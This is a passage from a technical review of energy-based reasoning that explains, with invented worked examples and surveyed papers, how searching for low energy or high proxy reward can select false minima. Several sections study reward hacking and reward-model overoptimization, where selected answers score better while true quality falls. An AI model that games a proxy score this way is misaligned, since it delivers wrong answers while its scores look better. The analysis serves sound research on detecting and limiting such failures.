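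*Planning as Descent* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2025) reduces the mismatch at an earlier stage by using the same descent procedure in training and in use. Like Johansson's, its energy function scores whole sequences of hidden states leading to a goal, but its training includes the kind of search it later guides.

### An energy trained to fall at every step

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also treats falling energy as a sign of progress, in language models that reason in hidden states instead of words. The researchers trained a function to decrease at each step between the end of the question and the start of the answer. It decreased at every step in 99.0% of cases, with a rank correlation above 0.99. They took this to confirm a "structured, contractive descent toward the final answer".

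But their loss rewards the function for giving later states lower energy. With its sign reversed, the function would rise at every step just as reliably, so the downward direction comes from the researchers' choice of loss. The result shows that early and late states are easy to tell apart. A function could separate them by detecting how far along the chain a state is, whether or not the chain leads to a right answer.

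An invented example shows why even a perfect correlation can be worthless for choosing answers. Suppose two runs on the same puzzle have these numbers of correct cells, and the energy depends only on the step:

| Step | Correct cells, run A | Correct cells, run B | Energy in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 65 | 46 | 3 |
| 3 | 85 | 47 | 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 48 | 1 |

In both runs, the energy falls at every step and the number of correct cells rises, so the rank correlation between the two is −1.00. Both runs end with an energy of 1, but run A solves the puzzle and run B gets fewer than half the cells right. Picking the answer with the lowest energy would therefore mean choosing between them at random. The correlation is computed within each run, so it doesn't show whether energy can identify the better of two runs.

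To test whether the language models' energy is related to correctness, the researchers would need to compare the energy of chains that end in right answers with that of chains that end in wrong ones.

### Descending on a score for correctness

Johansson plans to try energy functions tied directly to the quality of the decoded answer. One way would be to train a network to estimate whether the decoded answer is right, then change the hidden state to raise that estimate. The network would be trained on a much better target than Johansson's energy was, but the search over hidden states could still go wrong.

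HRM, the looped network whose states sometimes settled on wrong grids, uses its score for a more limited purpose. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM produces a grid after each burst of computation, along with a "halt or continue" score that determines whether to submit the grid or refine it further. HRM applies this score only to states it has produced itself. Descent creates new states by following whatever raises the score, so they may be unlike any the score was trained on.

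An invented hidden state of just two numbers, u and v, is enough to show how this can mislead the search. Suppose that u is near 0 when the network's answer is wrong and near 4 when it is right, and that v is always 0 in training. The decoder ignores v and changes its answer from wrong to right when u passes 2. The correctness score estimates the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right as

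$$s = 2u + 5v - 3.9.$$

On ordinary states this works well, giving a confidence of 0.02 at u = 0 and 0.98 at u = 4. Training does not affect the 5 in front of v, because v is always 0 during training. But confidence rises faster with v than with u. Following the slope up from u = 0 and v = 0 leads to u = 0.65 and v = 1.62, where the confidence is 0.996. The decoder still gives the same wrong answer there, because u is well below 2.

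Real hidden states have many more directions like v. A correctness score could be accurate on every state the network normally produces and still change steeply along directions that don't affect the answer.

### The same faults in other systems

The energy-based transformer of Gladstone and colleagues can't have Johansson's decoder problem when it predicts text, because the candidate it refines is already the prediction. The decoder in *Energy-Based Reasoners* trains on the kind of state it later decodes. Johansson's 56% is therefore no reason to expect a similar collapse in either system.

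*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) shows a related fault in planning. In its simulated task, Push-T, an agent pushes an object to a target position. The planner's original energy is the distance between a predicted hidden state and the hidden state of the goal. In one plotted example, this energy is low in a region where the predicted state, when a decoder translates it into a description of the scene, doesn't match the goal. Adding a second term that compares the decoded description with the goal raises the energy in that region and redirects the descent. The new term connects the energy to the decoded result, which Johansson's energy did not do, but it relies on the decoder being accurate in the states that the planner reaches.

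*How You Move Tells What You'll Do* (2026) reports a failure that occurred without descent or a learned energy function. The researchers searched for the movement that would bring a predicted video closest to a goal, measuring distance in the hidden states of a video model. The movements they found gave worse predictions than ignoring movement. Knowing the true movement improved the predictions at every time span tested, so useful information was available, but searching by distance didn't find it. The video model's hidden states mostly reflect visual similarity, and two clips from one recording are closer together than two clips of the same action from different recordings. The distance can therefore rule out futures that look obviously wrong, but it can't separate different movements that lead to similar-looking scenes.

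## What searching for low energy does to the evidence

Choosing the lowest-energy candidate has worked well in some experiments and badly in others. The energy-based reasoner's Sudoku accuracy never fell as the number of runs grew to eight, while the best-scoring of 1,024 Icelandic translations was almost entirely Chinese. Both results can come from the same selection process, because a candidate can have a low energy either when it is right or when the energy function is wrong about it, and selection favours both. Whether a low energy is evidence of a correct answer or of an error in the energy function therefore depends on how hard someone searched for it.

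### A good score with a few false minima

Suppose that a generator's candidates for one problem come in these proportions:

| Candidate | Share | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | −2 |
| Plainly wrong | 0.69 | 0 |
| False minimum (also wrong) | 0.01 | −5 |

For random candidates, a low value of this energy is strong evidence of correctness. A random correct candidate has a lower energy than a random wrong one 98.6% of the time (0.69/0.70). A random candidate with an energy of −2 or less is correct 97% of the time (0.30/0.31).

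Now draw N candidates independently and keep the one with the lowest energy. It is correct if the set contains at least one correct candidate and no false minimum. The chance of no false minimum is 0.99^N, but this includes the cases in which all N candidates are plainly wrong, which have a chance of 0.69^N. The accuracy is therefore

$$S_N = 0.99^N - 0.69^N.$$

The last column below shows the likelihood ratio for the event "lowest of N", which is the probability that a given correct candidate is selected divided by the probability that a given wrong candidate is selected.

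| N | Correct | Plainly wrong | False minimum | Average selected energy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | −0.65 | 1 |
| 5 | 79% | 16% | 5% | −1.83 | 9 |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 10% | −2.24 | 17 |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 63% | −3.90 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0% | nearly 100% | −5.00 | 0.0001 |

Accuracy peaks at ten candidates and falls back to 30%, the accuracy of a random pick, at about 120. The average energy keeps falling throughout, so someone who watched only the energies would think the answers were steadily improving. Every answer with the lowest energy, −5, is wrong.

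### Only the top of the ranking matters

Let u be a candidate's percentile, the share of the generator's candidates that have a higher energy, so that u is close to 1 for the lowest energies. Let r(u) be the share of candidates at that percentile that are correct. The lowest of N has a percentile with density N u^(N−1), so

$$S_N = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\, r(u)\, du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of formula for best-of-N with any score. In the example, with ties broken at random, r(u) is 1 between 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere, and the integral is again 0.99^N − 0.69^N. With 100 candidates, 63% of the weight falls on the top 1% of the ranking. The 98.6% for random pairs is an average over the whole ranking, so it is very weak evidence about that top 1%. The paper concludes that extra candidates can do harm only if r(u) decreases near the top of the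 ranking.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The paper defines reward hacking as a fall in true quality while the score still rises. Its main theorem is that true quality, under any bounded, non-negative measure, either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point.

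The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose candidates are correct between the 30th and 70th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.99th, and wrong everywhere else. Accuracy is then 41% for one candidate, 13% for the best of 12, 94% for the best of 500 and under 1% for the best of 50,000, which makes two turning points. The claim holds if r(u) rises and then falls at most once, as in the first example. Without that assumption, finding a peak at a small N doesn't rule out a higher one at a larger N.

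### Measurements on reward models

Most of the measurements come from reward models, whose scores are energies with the sign reversed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which were used to train other reward models, called proxies. The researchers then chose answers by proxy score and graded them by gold score. As they selected more strongly for proxy score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

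They measured how far selection had moved from the generator by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For the best of N it is log N − (N−1)/N, or about 1.4 for ten candidates and 3.6 for a hundred. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

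Random error alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution, then the expected quality given a score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\bigl(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr).$$

If answer quality and scoring error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better. Expected quality still rises with the score. For it to fall at the highest scores, errors there would have to be larger or more common than this model allows.

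More training data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 follow-up, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the peak gain as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

These experiments use one model to judge another, but *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a physics simulator as the ground truth. A robot's controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier with deliberately added errors chose one. Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But on some tasks, more candidates made the results worse. When the verifier misjudged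 the positions of objects, the robot handed over a soda in five of ten attempts with five candidates and in one of ten with 75.

The researchers also tried a rule that rejected every action the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The rule still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. The verifier had predicted that these actions were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could catch them.

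### When wrong answers have the longer tail

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct candidate and the best-scoring wrong one. Their result for normal distributions can be stated exactly. Fix one problem, write the score as −E, and assume that:

- the candidates are independent, and each is correct with the same probability p, where 0 < p < 1;
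- the scores of correct candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c;
- the scores of wrong candidates follow a normal distribution with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w.

Then, as N grows without limit,

$$S_N \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma_c > \sigma_w, \text{ or } \sigma_c = \sigma_w \text{ and } \mu_c > \mu_w,\\ 0 & \text{if } \sigma_c < \sigma_w, \text{ or } \sigma_c = \sigma_w \text{ and } \mu_c < \mu_w. \end{cases}$$

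The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). The second term keeps growing with m, so the group with the larger spread eventually produces the highest draw, however much lower its average is.

The first extra candidate follows a different rule. Let q be the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. With two candidates, selection succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and outscores the other, so

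$$S_2 - S_1 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q - p = p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

A second candidate therefore helps whenever q is above one half. Jiang and colleagues trained EORM's energy with a pairwise loss to order such pairs, but an energy can order pairs correctly on average even when the energies of wrong answers have the longer tail.

Yano and colleagues estimate the number of candidates at which the wrong answers catch up as

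$$N^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 2 and the correct scores have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate depends enormously on the spread of the wrong scores:

| Standard deviation of wrong scores | Approximate N* |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 2.0 | 7 |

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger spread, which the researchers take as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent. Gui and colleagues, however, found that failures in the tail were rare on real candidates, and all of them were in code generation. The two findings may be compatible, because a slightly larger spread among wrong answers guarantees failure eventually, but perhaps only after more candidates than anyone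 will ever draw.

The effect of adding candidates also depends on the tails of the score's error distribution. Gui and colleagues assume that true quality is bounded and that the score equals true quality plus an error. With normally distributed errors, adding candidates keeps improving the selected answer. With Laplace errors, which have a somewhat heavier tail, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected answer eventually becomes no better than a random one. If the errors vary most among bad answers, selection can do worse than random choice even with normally distributed errors.

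### Descent can leave the generator behind

Selection has a built-in limit. A text can be the best of N only if it is one of the N, so selection can make any text at most N times as likely as it was under the generator. Dai and Du give the full distribution for scores without ties:

$$P_N(y) = N\, P_{LM}(y)\, F(y)^{N-1},$$

where F(y) is the percentile called u above. If the generator gives a piece of nonsense a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, a search through a thousand candidates will practically never find it.

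Energy descent has no such limit, because it changes a candidate in whatever direction lowers the energy. Take a candidate made of 50,277 numbers, like those of the energy-based transformer for text, and suppose that the energy's slope with respect to each number is 0.01 in size. Changing every number by 0.001 in the favourable direction lowers the energy by

$$50{,}277 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.50.$$

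Changing each number by the same amount, up or down at random, typically changes the energy by only about 0.002, because most of the effects cancel. The best of a thousand such changes would lower it by about 0.007. One downhill step therefore lowers the energy more than any realistic amount of random sampling could.

Adversarial examples arise in the same way. An attacker follows a classifier's slope to change an image too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier gives it a different label. The many tiny changes don't affect the true answer, but their effects on the classifier's output add up. Descent finds right answers quickly for the same reason, where training has given the energy accurate slopes. Gladstone and colleagues describe their model's predictions as the result of optimising against the verifier, so inaccurate slopes affect the prediction itself, not just the choice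 among finished predictions.

### Evidence from energy models

No one seems to have published a test that deliberately attacks an energy-based transformer or reasoner with thousands of starts or very long descents and checks every answer. The closest is the experiment by Bakhtin and colleagues, in which five word replacements turned a biography into partial nonsense with a lower energy than the true text. In ordinary use, IRED, an earlier puzzle solver, sometimes gave an invalid Sudoku board a lower energy than the solution, and the energy-based transformer sometimes did worse with ten candidates than with two.

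The Sudoku results in *Energy-Based Reasoners* are the best counterevidence, but they cover only a few runs per puzzle. With eight full-length runs per puzzle, selection failed on 0.08% of puzzles. Even if false minima caused every failure, they would make up about 0.01% of runs. That rate would still cause nearly 10% of thousand-run searches to fail if the false minima were spread evenly over the puzzles. The published results don't show whether this would happen.

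False minima can also appear when a system adds up several energies that are each reliable. Dai and Du describe solvers that learn an energy for one kind of constraint and then add one such term for every constraint in a larger problem. Suppose each term is always 1 when its constraint is broken, and between 0 and 0.1, instead of exactly 0, when it is satisfied. Each term separates broken from satisfied constraints perfectly. On a problem with 100 constraints, a correct solution whose terms average 0.05 has a total energy of 5. An answer that breaks one constraint, and whose other 99 terms average 0.03, has a total of 3.97. Dai and Du note that summed energies can have such false minima, and that further training on complete solutions is one remedy.

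### Stopping early

The simplest protection is to draw fewer candidates or take fewer steps. In the first example, accuracy peaks at 88% with a limit of ten candidates. But the best limit depends on the problem. If only 3% of candidates are correct and false minima still make up 1%, accuracy with N candidates is 0.99^N − 0.96^N. This is 24% with ten candidates and peaks at 48% with about 45 candidates.

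Khalaf and colleagues find a limit on N with HedgeTune, which needs a sample of answers with both their scores and their true quality. Gui and colleagues use labelled answers to check the top of the ranking, and report that the result reliably predicts where a limit on N helps. This check depends only on the ranking, so it works equally well for energies on any scale.

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores of the candidates so far and assumes that the group with the higher average contains the correct answers. If the other group has the larger spread, the rule stops at the estimated N*, though never before 32 candidates. It improved accuracy on problems where extra candidates did harm, but not where they helped. Its assumption is safest for a reward model that already separates right from wrong answers. For an untested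 energy, the better-scoring group could consist of false minima.

Another option is to resample, as Deng and colleagues did, instead of always taking the lowest-energy answer. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' simulations, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more candidates and a well-chosen temperature, random choice raised true quality by 10% over always taking the best-scoring answer. Khattar and colleagues found smaller benefits. With 75 candidates and a verifier that exaggerated the arm's movements, the best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%. No single setting was best for every kind of error.

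### Keeping the generator's probability in the score

A system can also penalise candidates that the generator considers unlikely. Let q be the distribution of the answers that the system returns, and choose it to minimise

$$\sum_y q(y)E(y) + T \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{P_{LM}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average energy. The second is the KL divergence from the generator, and the temperature T sets its price. Writing π(y) = P_LM(y) exp(−E(y)/T)/Z, the whole expression equals

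$$T \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} - T\log Z.$$

The sum is zero when q = π and positive otherwise, so π is the best choice. Its logarithm is

$$\log \pi(y) = \log P_{LM}(y) - \frac{E(y)}{T} - \log Z,$$

and text a scores better than text b when

$$E(b) - E(a) > T\,[\log P_{LM}(b) - \log P_{LM}(a)].$$

A low energy can offset a text's low probability, and T determines by how much. Suppose a false minimum has an energy of −5 and a correct text has an energy of −2. With T = 1, the correct text scores better if it is more than e³, or about 20, times as probable under the generator as the false minimum. The required factor falls to 2.7 with T = 3 and rises to 403 with T = 0.5.

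A high temperature also weakens the energy's good advice. In the first example, drawing answers from π gives these results:

| T | Correct | Plainly wrong | False minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.3% | 93% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| 3 | 44% | 52% | 4% |

No temperature gets above about 55%, well below the 88% from taking the lowest-energy answer of ten. Choosing the single text with the highest combined score is also a problem, because log P_LM is a sum over all tokens. Two correct solutions of different lengths can easily differ by 15 in log-probability, which would outweigh an energy gap of 3 at T = 1. The penalty also doesn't help when the generator assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

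Gao and colleagues tested a KL penalty when training a language model against a proxy. The penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

An energy has a natural temperature when it is the negative log of a calibrated probability of correctness. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the generator's probability by V^α, where V is a verifier's estimate of the chance that a solution is correct. This matches the formula above with E = −log V and T = 1/α. If V is calibrated for each solution, P_LM × V is the probability that the generator writes the solution and that it is correct. At T = 1, π is then the generator's distribution restricted to correct solutions. When an energy's scale is arbitrary,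 there is no such reason to prefer one temperature.

### Training on the false minima

Training can target the false minima directly. *ZeroPoint* (2026) describes a loss that acts only on the incorrect answer with the lowest energy, E_low:

$$\max(0,\; m + E_{correct} - E_{low}).$$

With a margin m of 1, the false minimum in the first example gives a loss of 1 − 2 + 5 = 4, and training continues until the wrong answer's energy is at least 1 above the correct answer's. A plainly wrong answer gives no loss. A model that chooses from a short list can find the lowest-energy wrong answer by checking the whole list, but a text model has to search for it and will miss some low-energy wrong answers.

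Whittington describes the more general principle, which is to lower the energy of observed solutions and raise the energy of competing answers sampled from the model. Training the energy-based reasoner can correct a wider range of states because some descents start from pure noise, some from states that contain part of the solution, and some from states that already decode to the solution.

Suppose such training removes nine-tenths of the false minima in the first example, turning them into plainly wrong candidates. Accuracy is then 0.999^N − 0.699^N. It peaks at 98% with about 16 candidates, instead of 88% with ten, but still falls to 37% with 1,000 candidates, as it did before with 100. The remaining false minima are harder to find, both for the user's search and for the next round of training. Retraining can also create new ones, so someone who relies on the energy has to repeat the search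 on the new model.

### Letting the candidates vote

In lowest-energy selection, a false minimum is harmful because a single candidate can decide the result. In the weighted vote that Dai and Du describe, each candidate supports its final answer with weight exp(−E/T). At T = 1, a correct candidate in the example has a weight of 7.4, a plainly wrong one 1 and a false minimum 148. About 30 of 100 candidates are correct, and their combined weight of 222 outvotes one false minimum. If the plainly wrong answers all differ, the vote's accuracy with 100 candidates is about 73% when every false minimum has the same answer and about 99% when their answers differ. Lowest-energy selection gets 37% in both cases.

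An unweighted vote would do at least as well here, but it fails when the generator makes the same mistake more often than it answers correctly. If 40 of the 100 candidates were plainly wrong in the same way, they would outvote the 30 correct ones. With energy weights, the correct answer would win by 222 to 40. Energy-weighted voting therefore fails mainly when a wrong answer is both common and low in energy. A popular misconception may be both if the generator and the energy function were trained on the same texts.

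Fadeeva and colleagues use the verifier while the language model writes each solution, and take a vote afterwards. At each step, the model proposes a continuation, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on estimates of whether the step is correct and whether the solution is likely to end well. After five rejections, the system picks among the rejected proposals, favouring the better ones. It then takes an equal-weight vote among several solutions written this way. On five sets of reasoning problems, this was more accurate on average than ordinary voting, weighted voting and verifier-guided search. The theory behind the method is exact only when the system accepts one of the first five proposals, and at the mildest setting it rejected all five on about 46% of steps.

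## Constraints and tests that could justify relying on low energy

For some energies, people know in advance what value a correct answer must have. In the four-queens puzzle, a player places four queens on a 4 × 4 board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Every row and column must then hold exactly one queen, and every diagonal at most one. Let E be the number of rows, columns and diagonals that break their rule, and compare two placements:

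```
Placement A      Placement B
. Q . .          Q . . .
. . . Q          . . . Q
Q . . .          . Q . .
. . Q .          . . Q .
E = 0            E = 1
```

In placement B, the queens in the bottom two rows share a diagonal.

No term in this sum can be negative, so E is zero only if every term is zero. If the list of rules is complete, E = 0 proves that the placement is correct, however many candidates the search tried. Zero also means the same thing on every board, because E has no arbitrary constant that could differ from one board to another.

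If correct answers are known to have zero energy, a system can also detect when its search is stuck. Placement B has an energy of 1. It shares two queens with A and none with the puzzle's only other solution, so moving one queen can't solve it, and a search that moves one queen at a time can't lower its energy. With a learned energy, B might look like a finished answer. Here the system can detect that the energy isn't 0 and that it has to start again or report a failure.

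An energy of zero proves that a placement is a solution only if the energy includes every rule. Without the diagonal rule, it is only weak evidence. On the 4 × 4 board, 24 placements would then have an energy of zero, but only two of them (8%) are solutions. On an 8 × 8 board with eight queens, 40,320 placements would have an energy of zero, and only 92 of them (0.2%) are solutions.

Outside puzzles, it is hard to know whether the rules are complete or whether the program's inputs are accurate. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and concludes that rule-based checks can give strong guarantees, but only where the written criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its dynamics match the task. In one example, the rule is that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table. If a camera reports a height of 0.1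 metres when the true height is 0.3, the program applies the rule correctly but still accepts a failure.

### Adding up learned constraints

A system can also learn the individual rules from examples and add up their energies. Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, train an energy function on one small piece of a problem and then apply it to each piece of a larger one. For eight queens, the network learns from the rows of a single solved board, and the system applies it to every row, column and diagonal. For 3-SAT, which asks for true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses, the network learns about one clause at a time.

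The search refines many candidates in parallel. At each step it copies those with low energies, drops those with high energies, adds noise and takes a step downhill. The table shows how many of 100 attempts ended in a fully correct answer:

| Problem | 8 candidates | 1,024 candidates | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight queens | 9 | 97 | 41 |
| 3-SAT, 20 variables and 91 clauses | 30 | 91 | 58 |
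| 3-SAT, 50 variables and 218 clauses | 2 | 43 | 37 |

Adding candidates kept helping up to 1,024, so a wider search for low energy doesn't always make results worse. The energy values also mattered. An eight-queens model that learned only the energy's slopes solved 6 of 100, while one that also learned to separate valid from invalid examples by their energies solved 97.

Even so, 57 of the 100 answers to the largest 3-SAT problems violated at least one clause, although the answers satisfied 99.6% of the clauses on average. Oarga and Du counted these failures with an exact check, not with the energy. Further training on complete problems, which is meant to remedy false minima in summed energies, raised the score on the smaller 3-SAT problems from 57 to 91.

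How accurate would the learned terms have to be for a low total to prove anything? Suppose the true term for each rule is 0 when an answer satisfies the rule and at least 1 when it doesn't, and each learned term is within ε of the true one. With K rules, a valid answer has a total of at most Kε, and an invalid one has at least 1 − Kε. The two ranges can't overlap if Kε is below one half:

| Problem | Rules | Largest safe error per term |
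|---|---|---|
| Four queens | 18 | 0.028 |
| Eight queens | 42 | 0.012 |
| 3-SAT with 218 clauses | 218 | 0.002 |

Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models*, prove a more general result for searches over continuous numbers, where a decoder turns the final numbers into an answer. Let G be a reference energy under which every candidate that decodes to an invalid answer lies at least γ above the minimum. Let Δ be the largest difference between the learned energy E and G, and let the search end within δ of the lowest value of E. The candidate ŷ that it returns then satisfies

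$$G(\hat y) \le E(\hat y) + \Delta \le \min E + \delta + \Delta \le \min G + 2\Delta + \delta.$$

If 2Δ + δ is less than γ, the energy of ŷ is too low for an invalid candidate, so ŷ must decode to a valid answer.

This is a guarantee, but Δ is the worst error over every possible candidate, so testing a sample can't establish it. Roketlishvili and colleagues add that their theorem doesn't show how to build such an energy for an arbitrary problem. A fast, general way to build one would make it possible to solve problems such as 3-SAT quickly, which is probably impossible.

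Their own approach makes each term convex, or bowl-shaped. A sum of convex terms is also convex, so descent can't get stuck in a local minimum above the lowest point. But the lowest point may not be a valid answer. The four-queens puzzle has two solutions, and any convex energy that is lowest at both must be equally low at their average, which has half a queen on each of eight squares. Choosing between the two squares in each row by coin toss gives 16 possible placements, and only the original two are valid. The researchers add a small random push to break such ties, but say it doesn't guarantee a valid answer.

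### ERM: writing the energy from the rules

The other option is to learn only the solver and write the energy by hand. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (ERM) does this. EqR, a looped network, produces 128 candidate solutions to a puzzle, and ERM selects the one with the lowest energy, which requires no further training.

For Sudoku, the energy uses the probability that EqR gives to each digit in each cell. For every row, column and box, ERM adds up the probabilities of all the valid ways to fill it and takes the negative logarithm. Suppose a row has two empty cells that need a 4 and a 7, and two candidates give these probabilities (the numbers are invented, with the method's temperature set to 1):

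| | First cell | Second cell | Chance of a valid row | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 90% 4, 10% 7 | 20% 4, 80% 7 | 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Candidate 2 | 90% 4, 10% 7 | 80% 4, 20% 7 | 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 | 1.35 |

Taking the likeliest digits, candidate 1 has a 4 and a 7, while candidate 2 has two 4s and a much higher energy.

Some rules can't be fully checked one small part at a time. In a maze, ERM checks that every cell on the path except the start and the goal has two neighbours on the path. A path with a separate closed loop elsewhere in the maze would pass this check, so the energy has another term that penalises disconnected pieces.

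*Energy-guided Recursive Model* compares several ways of selecting from the same 128 candidates:

| Puzzles | One run | Majority vote | Learned halting score | Network's confidence | ERM | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (2,048) | 89.3% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Five kinds of pencil puzzle (301) | 68.4% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Mazes (1,000) | 89.1% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

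ERM chose a correct solution whenever there was one to choose, as a complete set of rules should. A plain program that rejects any grid with a broken rule would presumably have done as well, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't separate the contribution of ERM's local terms from that of an ordinary rule checker. The learned halting score, whose results are more informative, missed 14 of the 265 pencil puzzles that ERM solved.

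*Energy-Based Reasoners* criticises ERM because people have to design its energy around each task's rules. This is a fair objection to ERM as a general reasoning method, but those hand-written rules are also why its low energies can be trusted. If the energy is learned instead, tests are needed to show that its low energies can be trusted too.

### Labelling candidates and testing the ranking

The first step is to collect problems that the network never saw in training, generate candidates for them and label each one as right or wrong. The problems should be new, not just the candidates, because the network may have memorized answers to problems it was trained on. An exact checker should do the labelling where one exists. Otherwise, people should do it, or a model that didn't supply the energy's training labels, because the model that supplied them could accept the same wrong answers again.

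The number of labels limits what the test can establish. Even if all 300 accepted answers are correct, the true error rate could still be 1%, because a method with that error rate would make no mistakes in 300 answers about 5% of the time.

The next step is to test the ranking within each question by counting how often the right candidate has lower energy than the wrong one, across every right-wrong pair for that question, and then averaging over the questions. The same comparison should also be made for pairs from different questions and reported separately.

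Suppose, for example, that generators get easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and that the two kinds are equally common. An energy that is low for every answer to an easy question and high for every answer to a hard one would correctly rank 90% of pairs of correct and incorrect answers from different questions, counting ties as half. Within a question it would score 50%, the same as guessing. It could help decide which questions to pass to a person, but it would be useless for choosing among five solutions to the same question. An arbitrary offset for each question can cause the opposite problem, where the energy ranks answers well within a question but poorly across questions.

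### Calibrating the energy, then testing it on selected answers

If the ranking across questions is good, a calibration curve can turn energies into probabilities. A common choice is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid E) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(a + bE)}.$$

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an energy of −2 means an 82% chance of being correct, and an energy of 1 means 18%. The values of a and b are fitted on half of the labelled questions and tested on the other half. Of 200 test answers with a stated probability near 80%, about 160 should be right. A count below 149 or above 171 would suggest that the stated probabilities are inaccurate.

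If energies have a different offset for each question, subtracting the average energy of a question's candidate answers removes that offset. But this also removes any sign that all the candidates are wrong, because some candidate is always below the average unless they all tie.

A curve fitted to random candidates isn't enough for a system that searches, because selection picks out unusually low energies, including those that are low by mistake. The numbers in this table are invented. They show 1,000 questions, first with one random candidate each and then with the lowest-energy candidate of ten:

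| Energy | Random candidates | Share correct | Lowest of ten | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −4 | 275 | 91% | 700 | 71% |
| −4 to −1 | 250 | 50% | 272 | 25% |
| Above −1 | 475 | 5% | 28 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 57% |

Suppose the system states the probabilities from the third column, which are exactly right for random candidates. Its stated confidence in the selected answers would average 77%, but only 57% of them are correct. Selection has improved the answers but also made the stated confidence too high.

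To build the table, I assumed that half the questions are easy and half are hard. On an easy question, half the candidates have energies below −4, and all of those are correct. On a hard question, only 5% have energies that low, and all of those are wrong. Few random candidates are wrong answers with such low energies, but with ten tries, 40% of the hard questions produce at least one. With 100 tries, nearly all of them do, and the share of correct answers in the top row falls to about 50%.

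The remedy is to refit the curve on selected answers, using the same number of candidates as the finished system. In this example, an energy below −4 would then mean a 71% chance of being correct, but only with ten candidates. If a system refines its answers by descent, the curve must also be refitted at the number of steps the system actually uses. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* reports 999 correct mazes out of 1,000 with 16 passes of the network and 993 with 64. The two runs used different candidates, so the gap may be chance, but the extra passes didn't help, even though the energy kept falling over most of the range.

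A threshold can be easier to defend than a full curve. Wan and colleagues describe conformal prediction, which runs a predictor on held-out cases with known outcomes and uses a quantile of its errors as a safety margin. A similar procedure could work for energies. Suppose 199 of the selected answers in the labelled set are wrong, and the system accepts only energies below the tenth lowest of these. If the new questions resemble the old ones and the system searches in the same way, a new wrong answer is equally likely to have any rank among all 200, so it has a 5% chance of being accepted. This 5% applies only to wrong answers, so it does not limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

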